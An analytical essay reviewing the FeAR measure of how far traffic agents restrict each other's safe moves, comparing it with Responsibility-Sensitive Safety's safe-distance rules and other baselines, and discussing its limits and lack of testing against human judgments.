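The choice between norms can matter a great deal. In one example, a person walks towards two others. If the norm is to hold course and everyone gives way, all three are courteous. If the norm is to give way and nobody does, all three are assertive. If the norm is for everyone to move left, but the pair splits up and the single walker only slows down, that walker is courteous to one of the pair and assertive to the other.

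With constant velocity as the norm, FeAR can assign different degrees of responsibility to two cars travelling in line. Suppose the rear car accelerates, the front car brakes a third as hard, and they collide. Measures that count every alternative would usually hold both fully responsible. FeAR gives the rear car a responsibility of 0.5 towards the front car, and the front car 0.2 towards the rear car. George and colleagues suggest using such figures to divide each car's repair costs separately. The front car would be half responsible for its own damage, since FeAR also gives it 0.5 towards itself.

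That suggestion is hard to accept, because an agent's value for itself depends only on what the others did. The front agent's value for itself would still have been 0.5 if it had accelerated safely away, so the division of its repair bill doesn't depend on whether it braked.

### Looking back and planning ahead

When two agents' paths cross, one of them can be assertive under FeAR by slowing down, because it stays in the other's way for longer, and courteous by accelerating. Speed and responsibility therefore do not always go together. George and colleagues use this to analyse a near-gridlock in which four agents, moving in a ring, each cross in front of the next. All four are accelerating. Each makes room for the agent on its right while restricting the one in front of it, and this keeps them all moving, even though their acceleration might look aggressive.

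FeAR also gives a value when two agents pass close to each other on paths that never cross, where common measures such as time to collision are undefined. George and colleagues propose using FeAR to search large collections of traffic recordings for cases, including near misses, that experts should examine.

To plan ahead, an agent can predict what the others will do, calculate its FeAR towards each of them for every acceleration it might choose, and pick the best. George and colleagues tried this with one agent in the near-gridlock, assuming its predictions were correct. The agent still had to weigh the interests of several others, which it could do by minimizing its average FeAR, the highest FeAR it imposes on anyone, or the number of agents it restricts. These rules can recommend very different actions, so choosing between them is a decision about norms, as is choosing the moves de rigueur.

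### When several agents block the same moves

Comparing one agent's action with a single baseline causes the familiar problem with overdetermination. Suppose two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third that is standing still, and together leave it no safe move. If either had stayed put, the other alone would still have left it no safe move, so each has a FeAR of 0.

In 2026, George and colleagues therefore extended the measure to groups. The formula is the same, except that n* is the number of moves the affected agent would have if every member of the group had followed the norm. For the two agents closing in from opposite sides, the group's value is 1. In other cases, an agent makes a difference only once somebody else has followed the norm. If one car blocks three of a driver's moves and another blocks two of the same three, removing only the second car frees no moves, removing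 only the first frees one, and removing both frees all three.

An algorithm ranks the agents by this kind of dependence:

1. Discard every agent whose individual value is negative.
2. Look for single agents with a positive value, then for pairs, then for larger groups, leaving out anyone already found. These form the top tier.
3. Suppose that everyone found so far had followed the norm, and look for agents or groups that would then make a further difference. These form the next tier.
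4. Repeat until nobody else makes a difference.

George and colleagues applied it to a robot that crosses the paths of seven pedestrians and crashes into four. The individual values show the robot restricting three pedestrians, only two of whom it hits, while the group values show it helping restrict all seven. One of the pedestrians it hits appears unaffected under the individual measure because the robot and another pedestrian block the same two moves.

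They also ran three sets of simulations, with eight agents in each and 250 cases per set. Individual FeAR missed agents most often when everyone was crossing an intersection aggressively, and least often when everyone moved at random. It also missed more agents when the affected agent was close to the others.

The Shapley value is another way to rank the agents. In the robot example, its rankings agreed closely with the tiers, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 1, where 1 means complete agreement. The individual values agreed with the tiers less well, with correlations from 0.42 to 1 for the six agents where a comparison was possible. Shapley values require testing every group, so the tiers may be quicker to compute, but the tiers do not measure how much each agent contributed.

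The algorithm can still miss a group because it discards courteous agents at the start. Suppose Ann drives out of a space, which gives Carl one more safe move, but she stops where she and Bob both block two of his other moves. If only Ann had stayed put, Carl would have had one fewer safe move, so the algorithm discards her. If only Bob had stayed put, Ann would still have blocked both moves, so Bob has a value of 0. If both had stayed put, Carl would have had one more safe move. Because the algorithm has already discarded Ann, it never tests her and Bob together, so it finds nobody responsible.

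### Rules that settle responsibility in advance

A different approach is to specify what each driver must do and hold whoever breaks the rules responsible. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, present Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see well, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

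For a car following another, the key quantity is the safe distance. Write v_r for the rear car's speed, v_f for the front car's, and ρ for the rear driver's response time. Then the safe distance is:

- v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is 0. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a until its driver responds, then brakes at only b, the gentlest braking the rules allow. Meanwhile, the front car brakes at B, the hardest braking allowed. Once the cars are closer than the safe distance, each has a "proper response". The rear car must start braking at b or harder within the response time, and the front car must not brake harder than B.

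Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if every car responds properly. Two cars must get closer than the safe distance before they can collide, and proper responses then keep them apart. If there is a collision, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible.

This makes the driver behind responsible when the automated car brakes for a child, provided the automated car brakes no harder than B and the car behind was following too closely. FeAR's value, by contrast, depends on the norm. The braking car is assertive towards the one behind if the norm is constant velocity, but FeAR is 0 if the norm is to brake for children.

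But Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also depends on the numbers someone chooses for its rules. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres apart, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car, which responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the rules allow, hits it. If regulators set B at 8, the safe distance was 56.5 metres, so the rear driver was too close and is responsible. If they set it at 6, the safe distance was 48.2 metres, and the front driver is responsible for braking too hard.

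Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, and accept that the values may vary with the weather and the type of car. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes adjusting such limits while a car is driving, noting that grip and braking vary too much for any single set to suit all conditions. The safety proof also assumes that the other vehicles act responsibly, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, points out.

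George and colleagues object that human drivers may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out. They also object that every departure counts as a fault under the rules, even one that helps somebody, whereas FeAR can class a helpful departure as courteous. They suggest using the proper response as the move de rigueur. But FeAR needs a single action, and the proper response is usually a range, such as braking at b or harder, so someone would still have to choose an action from that range.

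### Other baselines

*CARGO* (2026), a method for training automated cars to cooperate, compares an agent's action with a safer alternative rather than with a norm. The agent is responsible for the extra risk it could have avoided, so a driver who follows every rule can still be responsible if another action would have been safer.

Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, use constant velocity as the baseline for judging how robots move among people. Their "responsibility" is each agent's share of the credit for averting a potential collision by changing course or speed. If a robot heads straight for a woman from behind and she jumps aside, she gets 100% and the robot 0%. They call the robot's behaviour completely unacceptable, and stress that their numbers can't be read as moral judgements without the context. FeAR has the same problem with this baseline, since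 the robot never changed its velocity and its value towards her would therefore be 0.

### What the count leaves out

FeAR's main advantage is that it needs only a norm and the agents' positions and movements. It does not require searching through contingencies or predicting what people were likely to do, and it works even when nothing has gone wrong. However, it measures how much one agent restricted another, not responsibility for an event, so a separate argument has to connect that restriction to the crash.

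Counting moves also treats them all as equally likely. Suppose a driver has ten safe moves but would seriously consider only one of them. Someone who blocks that move has a FeAR of 0.1, while someone who blocks the other nine has a FeAR of 0.9. Giving every move the same weight is an assumption about which moves matter, although George and colleagues describe the measure as independent of any model of behaviour. In the continuous version, the weights also depend on the chart's axes. If the axes showed forward and sideways acceleration instead of strength and direction, strong accelerations would take up more of the area and count for more.

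The measure also does not account for history. If the norm is constant velocity, a driver who stops for no reason in the fast lane of a motorway counts as assertive while braking. Once the car has stopped, staying still is constant velocity, so the driver's value falls to 0 just as others start to swerve. A norm of keeping up with the traffic would fix this case, but someone would have to identify that norm. The measure also excludes anything after the period it covers, so a move that makes a crash unavoidable just after that period still counts as safe.

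### No test against human judgments

None of the three FeAR papers compares the measure with people's judgments. George and colleagues rely on simulated examples and their own intuitions about them, but they use those intuitions inconsistently. They count FeAR's agreement with intuition about the robot and the pedestrian in its favour. Yet they also note that people tend to blame those who speed up, and they treat it as an insight when an accelerating agent counts as courteous under FeAR. That case would make a good experiment, since FeAR and the ordinary view of speeding imply opposite answers. Probst and colleagues have not tested their measure on people either, but plan to.

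How people feel about their own responsibility may not be a reliable standard. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tests whether drivers' sense of responsibility in partly automated cars is related to how often they take over and how far the car strays from its reference path. The researchers expected a relationship, but the data did not confirm it. There were tentative signs that drivers felt more responsible when they had intervened late or forcefully. The paper concludes that traffic needs objective measures of responsibility, partly because outside observers may blame drivers wrongly. But if human judgments are too unreliable to test such a measure, its supporters need some way other than agreement with their own intuitions to show that it is right.
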